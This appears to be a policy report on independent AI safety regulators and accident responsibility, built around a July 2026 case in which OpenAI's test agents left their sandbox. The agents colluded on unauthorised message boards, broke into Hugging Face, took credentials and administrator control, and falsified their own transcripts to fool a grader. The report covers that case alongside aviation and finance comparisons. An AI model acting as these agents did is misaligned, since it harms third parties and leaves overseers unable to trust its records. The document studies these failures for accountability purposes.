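# Independent regulators for AI safety testing and accident responsibility

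## What an independent AI safety regulator does

An independent AI safety regulator is a public or publicly licensed body that tests AI systems for safety, investigates why accidents involving them happened, and helps determine who is responsible. It takes no instructions from the companies that build AI or from the people and organisations that use it. Aviation, medicine and banking have had such bodies for decades, and people designing one for AI tend to use one of these as a starting point.

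An independent AI safety regulator tests systems and investigates accidents. Before a system is released, testers look for dangerous abilities or failures. Testing continues after release because a system that behaved well in a laboratory may behave differently on a wet road or in a crowded hospital. When something goes wrong, investigators reconstruct what the system and the people around it did, and determine which of those actions caused the harm. The two jobs help each other, since what investigators learn from an accident can become the basis for a new test. They also conflict when the regulator has to explain the failure of a system it approved, because it must then examine its own approval.

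Most of these accidents involve a developer, an operator and a user. The developer is the company that built and trained the system. The operator is the organization that put it to use, such as a hospital or a car fleet. The user is the person who was relying on it at the time, such as a doctor or a driver. Each has reasons to prefer an account that blames someone else.

### Four kinds of body

A safety regulator in the strict sense is a public body with legal power to set safety requirements, demand tests, and stop or restrict a product. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, can keep a drug off the market. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how bank supervisors use this kind of power. They begin with questions, move on to warnings and then orders, and as a last step can freeze a product or withdraw a licence. These powers work only if the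 supervisor is willing to use them. The Swiss supervisor FINMA voiced concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years without using its strongest measure, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend.

An accident investigator determines why an accident happened and recommends changes, but does not punish anyone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works this way, determining probable causes and issuing recommendations (NTSB, *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, 2025). Recommendations are not binding, so an investigator needs a regulator or legislature to act on its findings.

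An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that the government licenses to check a developer's safety work. Several American bills would create such bodies. Because IVOs are private, they can pay the high salaries that experts in the technology command. But developers are also their customers, so an IVO that fails too many developers may lose business.

The remaining kind is the industry self-regulator under public supervision. Its American model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers. According to the Cato Institute, industry participants write the rules, inspect firms and expel offenders, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews the rules and keeps authority over the most important decisions. In April 2026 a contributor to Lawfare proposed a FINRA for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI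 models. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own version on 14 July. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. The SEC would oversee the new body too, which is convenient because no other federal agency has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to a self-regulator, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026).

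Critics of self-regulators call them opaque private bodies that exercise powers belonging to government. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) repeats that complaint but still favours a self-regulator for AI, because frontier AI moves faster than federal rulemaking. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so it doesn't depend much on any single broker. An AI self-regulator would depend more on each member, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and each would supply a large part of its budget. A poor choice of regulator would also be hard to undo. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, warns that institutions resist change once they exist and that early decisions about them constrain later policy.

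### Cause, fault, liability and blame

When people ask who was responsible for an accident, "responsible" can mean several things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart listed four senses in 1968, and *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) criticizes debates about AI for seldom distinguishing such senses. Four questions about responsibility need separate answers.

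Attribution is a factual finding that particular acts, omissions or faults caused the accident. Whether anyone was at fault depends on a standard of conduct, since a person can cause harm while taking every reasonable precaution. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, and under strict liability a company can owe it without having been careless. Blame is a moral judgement and has the most demanding conditions of the four, because we normally look for intention, knowledge or control before we condemn someone.

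The Deepwater Horizon disaster of April 2010 shows that who is at fault for an accident, who must compensate the victims and who is blamed can have different answers. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson 2014) uses it as a case. A drilling rig that BP operated in the Gulf of Mexico exploded, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly 5 million barrels of oil. A national commission traced the immediate causes to a series of identifiable mistakes. Senior managers and government regulators were also at fault because they had not properly overseen the risks. The government held BP responsible for the clean-up and for compensating victims. The commission did not try to assign blame to particular people.

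After an accident, a safety regulator has to decide whether the product may stay in use, often before anyone has settled the cause, fault or liability. An accident investigator deals with cause, while courts deal with fault and liability and have methods for dividing compensation among several parties. Treating these questions as one does harm. If paying implied guilt, companies would fight every claim to the end. If nobody had to pay until someone was proved guilty, victims would bear the loss in the cases where guilt is hardest to prove.

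### Independence from whom

A regulator's independence has to be assessed separately for each party that could influence it. A regulator that ministers cannot control may still depend on funding from the companies it inspects.

Developers are the most obvious threat to a regulator's independence because they have the money, the technical staff and most of the evidence. Operators and users also have an interest in its findings. A hospital would rather hear that a diagnostic system was defective than that its staff ignored the system's warnings, and an investigator who favoured the hospital would be unfair to the developer. Government has several, sometimes conflicting, interests. It may want a national AI industry to succeed, or want to punish a company that has annoyed it. Its ministries and armed forces also operate AI systems, so a regulator inside one of those ministries would be investigating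 its own employer.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971. Capture can happen without bribery, because an inspector who learns everything from one company's engineers and hopes to work with them may come to see risks as they do.

Five questions help test a regulator's independence: who appoints its head, who can dismiss the head, who funds it, who supplies its evidence, and where its staff work next. Rosenbacke and colleagues reduce these to who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. They point to NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks any software whose failure could endanger astronauts. As a warning about funding, they cite Enron, the energy company that paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions. Andersen approved Enron's accounts, and both firms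 collapsed. A levy on the whole industry reduces this kind of financial dependence, provided the money goes into a pool that no single developer can withdraw from.

A regulator's access to evidence is harder to secure than its funding. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access of the kind an employee has, and OpenAI followed. This would let evaluators see a good deal but not stop anything, so Rosenbacke and colleagues regard the plan as an audit and want a supervisor with authority to halt a training run or a release. The test about future jobs is also hard to settle, because a long ban on moving to industry protects the regulator's judgement but deters the few people qualified to do the work.

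### Measuring independence

Political scientists distinguish a regulator's formal independence, its protections in law, from its actual independence, the extent to which it makes decisions without outside pressure. Most of their data concern pressure from politicians.

*The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi, 2005) scores regulators' formal independence from 0 to 1 by averaging five dimensions: the status of the agency's head, the status of its board, its relations with government and parliament, its financial and organisational autonomy, and its regulatory powers. On dismissal, for example, a head whom nobody can remove scores 1, one whom the government can remove only for reasons unrelated to policy scores 0.67, and one who serves at the appointer's discretion scores 0. Across 106 regulators in 17 West European countries and seven sectors, the average was 0.41 and the highest score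 was 0.83. About a fifth scored 0 because a ministry did the regulating itself.

Telecoms and electricity regulators scored about twice as high for independence as regulators of medicines, food safety and the environment. Gilardi argues that governments give up some control over regulation when they need to reassure investors, who fear that the rules will change after they invest. Protecting the public creates less of that pressure. By subject matter, an AI safety regulator belongs with the less independent group, but this pattern is only a tendency. Sweden's medicines regulator scored 0.69, while Spain's electricity regulator scored only 0.44.

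The way the index scores funding matters a great deal for AI. An agency funded entirely by industry fees scores 1, and one funded by the government scores 0. This makes sense for measuring independence from politicians, but measuring independence from industry would require roughly the opposite scoring.

Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, object that Gilardi also confuses independence with power, since an agency can have narrow powers and use them freely. They surveyed 175 agencies worldwide and tested how well each legal protection distinguished more independent agencies from less independent ones. They dropped the question of who appoints the agency's head because the answer had no sensible relation to the other protections. The formal method of appointment is therefore a poor guide to how well the rest of the statute protects an agency, though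 appointments could still undermine its independence.

Actual independence is harder to observe. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, followed the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 West European agencies and used two signs of political pressure. One is vulnerability (VUL), the share of changes of government after which the agency's chief executive also changed within six months. The other is turnover (TOR), which is 1 divided by the average number of years a chief executive stays. They put both on a common scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and combined them:

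actual independence = 1 − (TOR + VUL) / 2

Governments rarely dismissed regulators openly. More often they declined to renew a regulator's term, as Portugal's government did with Abel Mateus, the head of its competition authority, after he quarrelled with ministers over his measures against former state-owned utilities. A long, non-renewable term would remove this way of putting pressure on regulators.

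Formal and actual independence were almost uncorrelated in the raw data (0.03). After Hanretty and Koop accounted for differences between countries, a rise of one standard deviation in formal independence was associated with a modest rise in actual independence, about 0.2 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.82. The rule of law had by far the largest effect. Veto players, the parties or chambers whose consent a government needs before it can act, probably explain part of the weak raw correlation. Gilardi found weaker legal protections in countries with many veto players, while Hanretty and Koop found that agencies in such countries were freer in practice. Together, these patterns would partly hide the effect of formal independence in a simple correlation.

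Turnover cannot reveal capture, because a regulator whom the industry likes may stay for twenty years. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) reports work that examined independence from both politicians and industry, using signs such as job moves between regulator and industry, frequency of contacts, and whether the agency's budget was adequate. It concludes that regulators are neither systematically under political control nor systematically captured, and that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. In its comparison of 16 regulators, formal scores explained about 5 percent of the variation in actual independence from politicians. Germany's financial regulator was more independent than its statute suggested, and Sweden's was less so. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the larger study.

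Independence does not guarantee competence, either. Britain's Financial Services Authority was independent in law and in practice and had more than 2,500 staff, but it still drew public blame for failing to prevent the financial crisis.

### What makes an attribution fair

A fair procedure tells a party what it is accused of, lets it see the evidence and respond at a hearing, and allows no one to judge their own case. Courts have applied these rules for centuries, but AI makes disclosure especially difficult because the decisive evidence may be a model and its logs on the developer's own servers. A driver blamed for a crash cannot properly answer the accusation without examining them. The rule against judging one's own case applies both to developers that certify their own products and to a regulator that investigates a system it approved.

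A fair result assigns responsibility according to control, knowledge and benefit. Control and knowledge are the traditional conditions, since it seems wrong to hold people responsible for what they could neither influence nor foresee. Benefit matters for a different reason: whoever profits from a risky activity should also bear its losses, which is a common argument for strict liability. The three criteria can apply to different parties. For example, a hospital may benefit most from a diagnostic system that only its developer understands, while the doctor on duty has the last chance to overrule it.

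The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) also describes the reverse, in which public explanations put the blame on the model and the people behind it escape responsibility. Either result can follow from a procedurally fair hearing, so a regulator has to assign responsibility correctly as well as follow fair procedures.

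### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that responsibility for an accident can always be assigned fairly. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that people can control an ordinary machine because its operating manual describes what it will do. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is therefore responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that learns fits neither pattern, because its rules change while it runs. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive for half an hour, causing an expensive missed meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted that behaviour, and the building's owner did nothing wrong. Some errors are also unavoidable when a machine learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that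 nobody can justly be held responsible for some of what they do.

In a footnote he concedes that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without adequate warning. He treats this as a separate point, but it considerably weakens the argument. Even if a manufacturer cannot foresee a particular error, it can foresee that errors will occur, and can decide whether to sell, what to test and how to limit the damage. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* likewise argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls people who think the gap cannot be resolved "fatalists" and those who trust existing institutions to handle it "deflationists", and places various constructive proposals between the two.

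Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject both extremes. They argue that Matthias's gap, a gap in culpability, is one of four. The other three concern people's ability to explain their decisions to each other, public bodies' ability to explain theirs to citizens, and the awareness and motivation that engineers and users need to prevent harm. Strict liability would compensate victims, but it would not by itself fill the remaining gaps, and people who can always excuse themselves have less reason to be careful.

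### The problem of many hands

The same difficulty arises in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. AI adds more contributors. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example, an automated car involves the driver, the carmaker, its software suppliers, other drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the problem to groups of AI agents, where the developer's instructions, the user's request, the model's own output and the actions of other agents all affect what happens.

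Thompson accepts that organisations can properly be made to pay fines and compensation, but holding only the organisation responsible treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent. He recommends describing the failure more narrowly. For example, even if no one person caused "the oil spill", somebody skipped the usual precautions in drilling the well. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen that particular lapse, if lapses of that type are common enough that any competent manager would expect them.

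Some harm will still go beyond what individuals did wrong. To prevent it from recurring, Thompson proposes an independent investigation to separate personal errors from defects in the organisation, and named overseers to correct those defects. If the failure recurs, everyone knows who had the duty to prevent it, even if many people contributed.

An accident investigation has to be specific enough to show reformers which jobs need changing. Thompson faults the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for failing to do this, because it deliberately avoided blaming individuals and attributed much to a "failure of imagination". An investigator can record who did what without punishing anyone, and Thompson wants that record to guide reform.

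Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI developers record every consequential decision before acting on it, naming the person who made it and anyone who objected. Reviewers would later judge whether that person had disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings, and would defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly. This closes part of the gap in responsibility, because the decision to release an unpredictable system is predictable and an identifiable person makes it. But the objectors' names and the underlying evidence would go to a supervisor outside the company, and if the developer could choose or dismiss that supervisor, it would still control what happened next.

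## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task with little human direction. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another. No law required an independent investigation, but OpenAI invited outside investigators and kept control over what they could examine and publish.

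The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face later counted roughly 17,600 automated actions, according to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own.

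The agents gained access to five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI later reported that the agents had also obtained credentials on four other platforms.

### An inquiry on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI turned to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, and on 29 July the two agreed terms for an investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, while Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, and joined under a contract with METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment but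 accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data.

OpenAI chose the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, and the parties agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. The seventh, which OpenAI added, was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

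The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to fix the problem. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, although OpenAI had said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May. They also did not examine the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. The inquiry therefore dealt almost entirely with the agents' actions. An accident investigator also needs to examine the company's actions, because people at the company will have to carry out any recommendation.

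OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty and withheld some context about how the main model was trained. It also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. As a safeguard, the investigators included a statement at the top of the report on whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the text saying so. They stated that it had not. Readers have to take their word for this, but the statement is useful because a company that insisted on hiding an important finding would at least have to let the investigators disclose that something was missing.

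METR had no fee at stake, but it depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They write that this worry affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have this worry.

For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts (records of individual agents' actions and reasoning), which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The additional transcripts led them to revise their report substantially. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said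 it had deactivated, encrypted and made inaccessible to its own researchers.

### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. After the attack began, over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined it. In their written reasoning, they described the attack as unethical and outside their task, but gave helping the other agents as a reason to join.

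Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored, whereas Hugging Face's inquiry had indicated that they were looking for the answers. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be broken into by the permitted method, which means that many agents had an impossible task. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but they reasoned as if an automated grader would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader.

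If the motive had been to steal answers, the obvious way to prevent a repeat would be to guard the answers better. The remedy for impossible tasks is to screen them out before a test starts, which any other developer using the same test could also do.

### Records that agents can alter

Many of the agents in this incident tried to alter their own transcripts, which makes those transcripts less reliable evidence than flight recorders usually are after a plane crash. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 percent of the agents in the dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained successful falsifications, in which the recorded action differed from what the agent had done.

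The falsifications they found were small, obvious experiments. In every case they saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automated grader, never about fooling people. This affects how alarming the behaviour was, but a false record also misleads human readers, even when it was meant for a grader.

Wijk and colleagues argue that if agents had falsified records on a large scale, they should also have found some moderately serious cases, and they found none. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because good falsifications are the hardest to find. Their copy of the message board may also have been altered. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator control of the system that held the board. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

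Some evidence was lost for a more ordinary reason, a security fix. On 6 July, five days before the attack began, OpenAI replaced the system on which agents had left earlier messages, which erased those messages. Engineers can destroy evidence this way without acting in bad faith, because they want to fix the faults they find and may not know that the records will be needed to investigate an accident. A rule about which records to keep therefore has to be in force before an accident happens.

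Many transcripts were also millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5 percent of the agents involved. It made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis, but were not confident that they would have detected them. They also say that the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. A public investigator could at least have models from several developers check one another's work.

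### What the law required OpenAI to report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. In their July paper *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubted that the Hugging Face attack met this definition. Three of its four categories require actual harm, at minimum bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

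Each part of the fourth category was debatable. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so any deception probably occurred outside a test designed to provoke it. In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's later findings about altered transcripts strengthened the case for deception. Increased catastrophic risk was the hardest requirement to meet, because nobody had been physically injured and the financial damage was limited.

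California officials said that the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Arnold and Llerena had identified the underlying flaw, which is that a developer must know whether an incident shows deception or catastrophic risk before the duty to report applies, even though the purpose of reporting is to find that out. Even when the duty does apply, the developer has to provide little more than the date and a brief summary.

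OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

### Calls for stronger investigations

In late July, before its inquiry began, METR had itself called on AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and to find the root causes of the worst ones. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or review them in depth. According to The Decoder, the researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also ask for a model to be retrained without part of its data, to see whether the behaviour disappeared. With interviews and most of the transcripts, METR's inquiry at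 OpenAI could explain what the agents were trying to do. It could not explain why training had produced agents that would do this, because it had access to neither the main model nor the training data.

Arnold and Llerena want government to have the power to demand answers from AI companies. They would extend reporting to incidents that cause no harm, and to models that a company uses only internally, since those are often more capable than any model on sale and may run with fewer safeguards. Agencies could refine the rules as the technology changes and investigate when a report left important questions open. States would share what they learned with the federal government, although some state laws now restrict this. Arnold and Llerena don't propose a new agency to exercise these powers, and they expect outside auditors to do some of the fact-finding. A federal accident investigator modelled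 on the NTSB could bring the fact-finding powers together in one agency.

GovAI makes seven recommendations:

- Extend mandatory reporting to near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not.
- Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- Require more reliable ways of tracing an action to the agent that took it.
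- Specify which data developers must preserve.
- Try out safe harbours, or legal protections, for developers that report early and candidly.
- Require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would probably have made the most difference in July. Agents were already exchanging unauthorised messages on 26 June, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage inside OpenAI. A duty to report near misses during testing might have brought in an outside investigator a week before the attack. That would depend on the reporting threshold, because a rule broad enough to cover every internal outage would produce more reports than the investigator could handle.

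### Secrecy, cost and the number of incidents

An investigator who publishes everything could reveal trade secrets or give attackers instructions. The METR inquiry suggests that this risk is manageable, since METR read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and still published a detailed account. But the final decision about what to remove, which OpenAI made in this case, needs to move to someone else. A public investigator could make it after hearing the company's objections, and a court could settle disputes.

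Cost is a weaker objection to short inquiries than to long ones. An inquiry that takes three people, six days and $400,000 in computing is a very small expense for a company of OpenAI's size. METR estimates that a full root-cause investigation could take weeks or months, and retraining a large model to test a theory could cost far more. That expense makes sense only for the worst cases. For the rest, Arnold and Llerena suggest cheaper options, such as periodic reports and a simple initial notice followed by details once the emergency is over.

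Critics of similar ideas in cybersecurity have worried about speed. In R Street Institute's *Can NTSB-style oversight work for cybersecurity?*, Tatyana Bolton argued that "the timelines alone would make a 'cyber NTSB' almost impossible". METR's publication within four weeks of agreeing terms partly answers this concern. METR met that timeline by leaving out most of the questions about OpenAI's conduct and relying on an AI model it did not fully trust.

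Whether a standing body would have enough work depends on what counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 paper, includes near misses in its working definition. Under a broad definition, there are already many incidents. In a May 2026 report on four developers, METR documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. According to California's complaint, as reported by Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

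Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four groups against five AI companies, gives higher figures. It refers to reports that developers were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of such events. Its examples range from unauthorised access to an Australian government health database to a false report to the Philadelphia police. These are allegations, and many of the events may be trivial. For comparison, the NTSB leads or supports more than 1,000 domestic investigations. Even eighty losses of control at a single company would be enough to occupy a small permanent team, which would have to choose the few that deserved a long investigation.

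### Who was responsible

OpenAI was the developer, operator and user, since it built the models, ran the test and was the only one using the agents. Others contributed in minor ways. ExploitGym's creators had unintentionally included impossible tasks, and someone had left working Hugging Face credentials exposed online, but neither had any control over the agents.

The remaining question is whether OpenAI was at fault. After the outage on 4 July, OpenAI opened a security investigation and paused a number of evaluations. On 7 July it approved a restart, and its researchers launched tens of thousands of agents. The attack began four days later. The approval is the kind of narrowly described decision that Thompson recommends looking for. It should be possible to establish what the person who approved the restart knew, but METR's terms excluded the question.

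State governments responded to the incident as law enforcers. Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it misled the public about its safeguards.

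California is suing for unfair business practices and public nuisance, which means interference with rights that a community shares. It wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two OpenAI entities would owe $400,000. A court could count violations in other ways and reach a much larger sum, but the orders probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

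OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. METR's 44 cases support the claim that the problem is widespread. If it is, it is harder to argue that OpenAI fell below the industry's usual standard, but the attack was no less foreseeable. If anything, knowing that every lab has this problem gives a company more reason to be careful before restarting a test.

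The dispute also shows how differently a company treats an investigator and a prosecutor. California Attorney General Rob Bonta complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the complaint is accurate, METR obtained far richer evidence by invitation than California did by subpoena. METR could not fine anyone, and OpenAI controlled what it published. California did learn of the 80 incidents, which METR had no mandate to count, but OpenAI's admission then appeared in the lawsuit, and other developers will have noticed that. GovAI's safe harbour is meant to address this problem, but it would need careful limits, or a company could escape responsibility for almost anything by reporting it first.

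### Access to staff

An investigator could not learn everything about the restart decision from documents and transcripts, and would also need to hear from the people who took part in it. A dispute at OpenAI showed why they might hesitate to talk. On 9 October the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust", saying that they had broken policies on handling sensitive information. The three reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

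The public evidence does not show who is right. But the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That effect would not depend on OpenAI's motives. An employee who is unsure which conversations with an outside evaluator are allowed has good reason to keep quiet. A statute could specify what staff may tell an official investigator and forbid retaliation for it. Clear rules would also help the company, because it could still discipline someone who passed secrets to anyone else.

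### When the evaluator causes the incident

OpenAI's agents escaped from a test that OpenAI was running, so an outside evaluator was the natural choice to investigate. The November 2026 reports by Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs concern incidents caused by evaluators' own tests. Such an evaluator chose the safeguards, holds the records and has a reputation to protect, much as OpenAI did in July, and its independence from the developer does not remove this conflict of interest. A public regulator that ran hazardous tests would have the same conflict, which is a strong reason to give accident investigation to a separate body.

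## The Boeing 737 MAX and testing delegated to the manufacturer

American aviation already separates accident investigation from regulation. The NTSB investigates crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft and can ground unsafe ones. But the FAA lets manufacturers do much of the checking needed for certification. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. By March 2019, two of these aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. Although the FAA was legally independent of Boeing, it relied on the company for most of its information about the aircraft.

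### How delegation works

A manufacturer has to show that its design meets the FAA's rules, and the FAA has to find that it does. The law allows the FAA to delegate that finding to qualified outsiders, including the manufacturer's own employees. Since 2009 Boeing has had an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a unit of employees paid by Boeing checks the company's work on the FAA's behalf. FAA staff supervise and audit the unit, and can choose to check any item themselves.

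An expert panel appointed by the Transportation Secretary explained why the FAA delegates work in its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020). The FAA's certification service had about 1,340 staff, compared with some 7,500 people and organisations doing delegated work. Boeing's unit alone had 1,399 members. Engineers who leave industry for the regulator also lose touch with new technology. If the FAA did everything itself, there would be a backlog of approvals, including those for safer designs, and Congress would have to pay for thousands more engineers.

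The FAA usually delegates more tasks as a project advances and the agency becomes comfortable with the design. On the MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). That month, Boeing surveyed the employees who acted for the FAA. Of the respondents, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

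### How MCAS became dangerous

Boeing built the MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the 737, a 1967 design that sits close to the ground. To make the engines fit, Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. As a result, when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) was high, the nose tended to rise further, which could lead to a stall. In one test manoeuvre, the control column also felt lighter than the rules allowed.

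Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Boeing had a financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX, and Southwest had firm orders for 200. In June 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee acting on the FAA's behalf agreed to this description.

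The original MCAS was meant for rare high-speed manoeuvres. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where a single activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original 0.6 degrees. Within hours of approving this change internally, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign until after the first crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

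Boeing's safety assessment depended on what pilots would do if MCAS activated by mistake. Boeing and the FAA expected them to recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser, a known fault, and cut the stabiliser's electric power with two switches. Both organisations rated a false activation as less hazardous than an ordinary runaway stabiliser. Federal guidance assumes that a pilot responds within four seconds. In 2012, however, a test pilot in a Boeing simulator took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". At least six internal Boeing documents recorded this, and at least four Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and no rule required the employees to do so.

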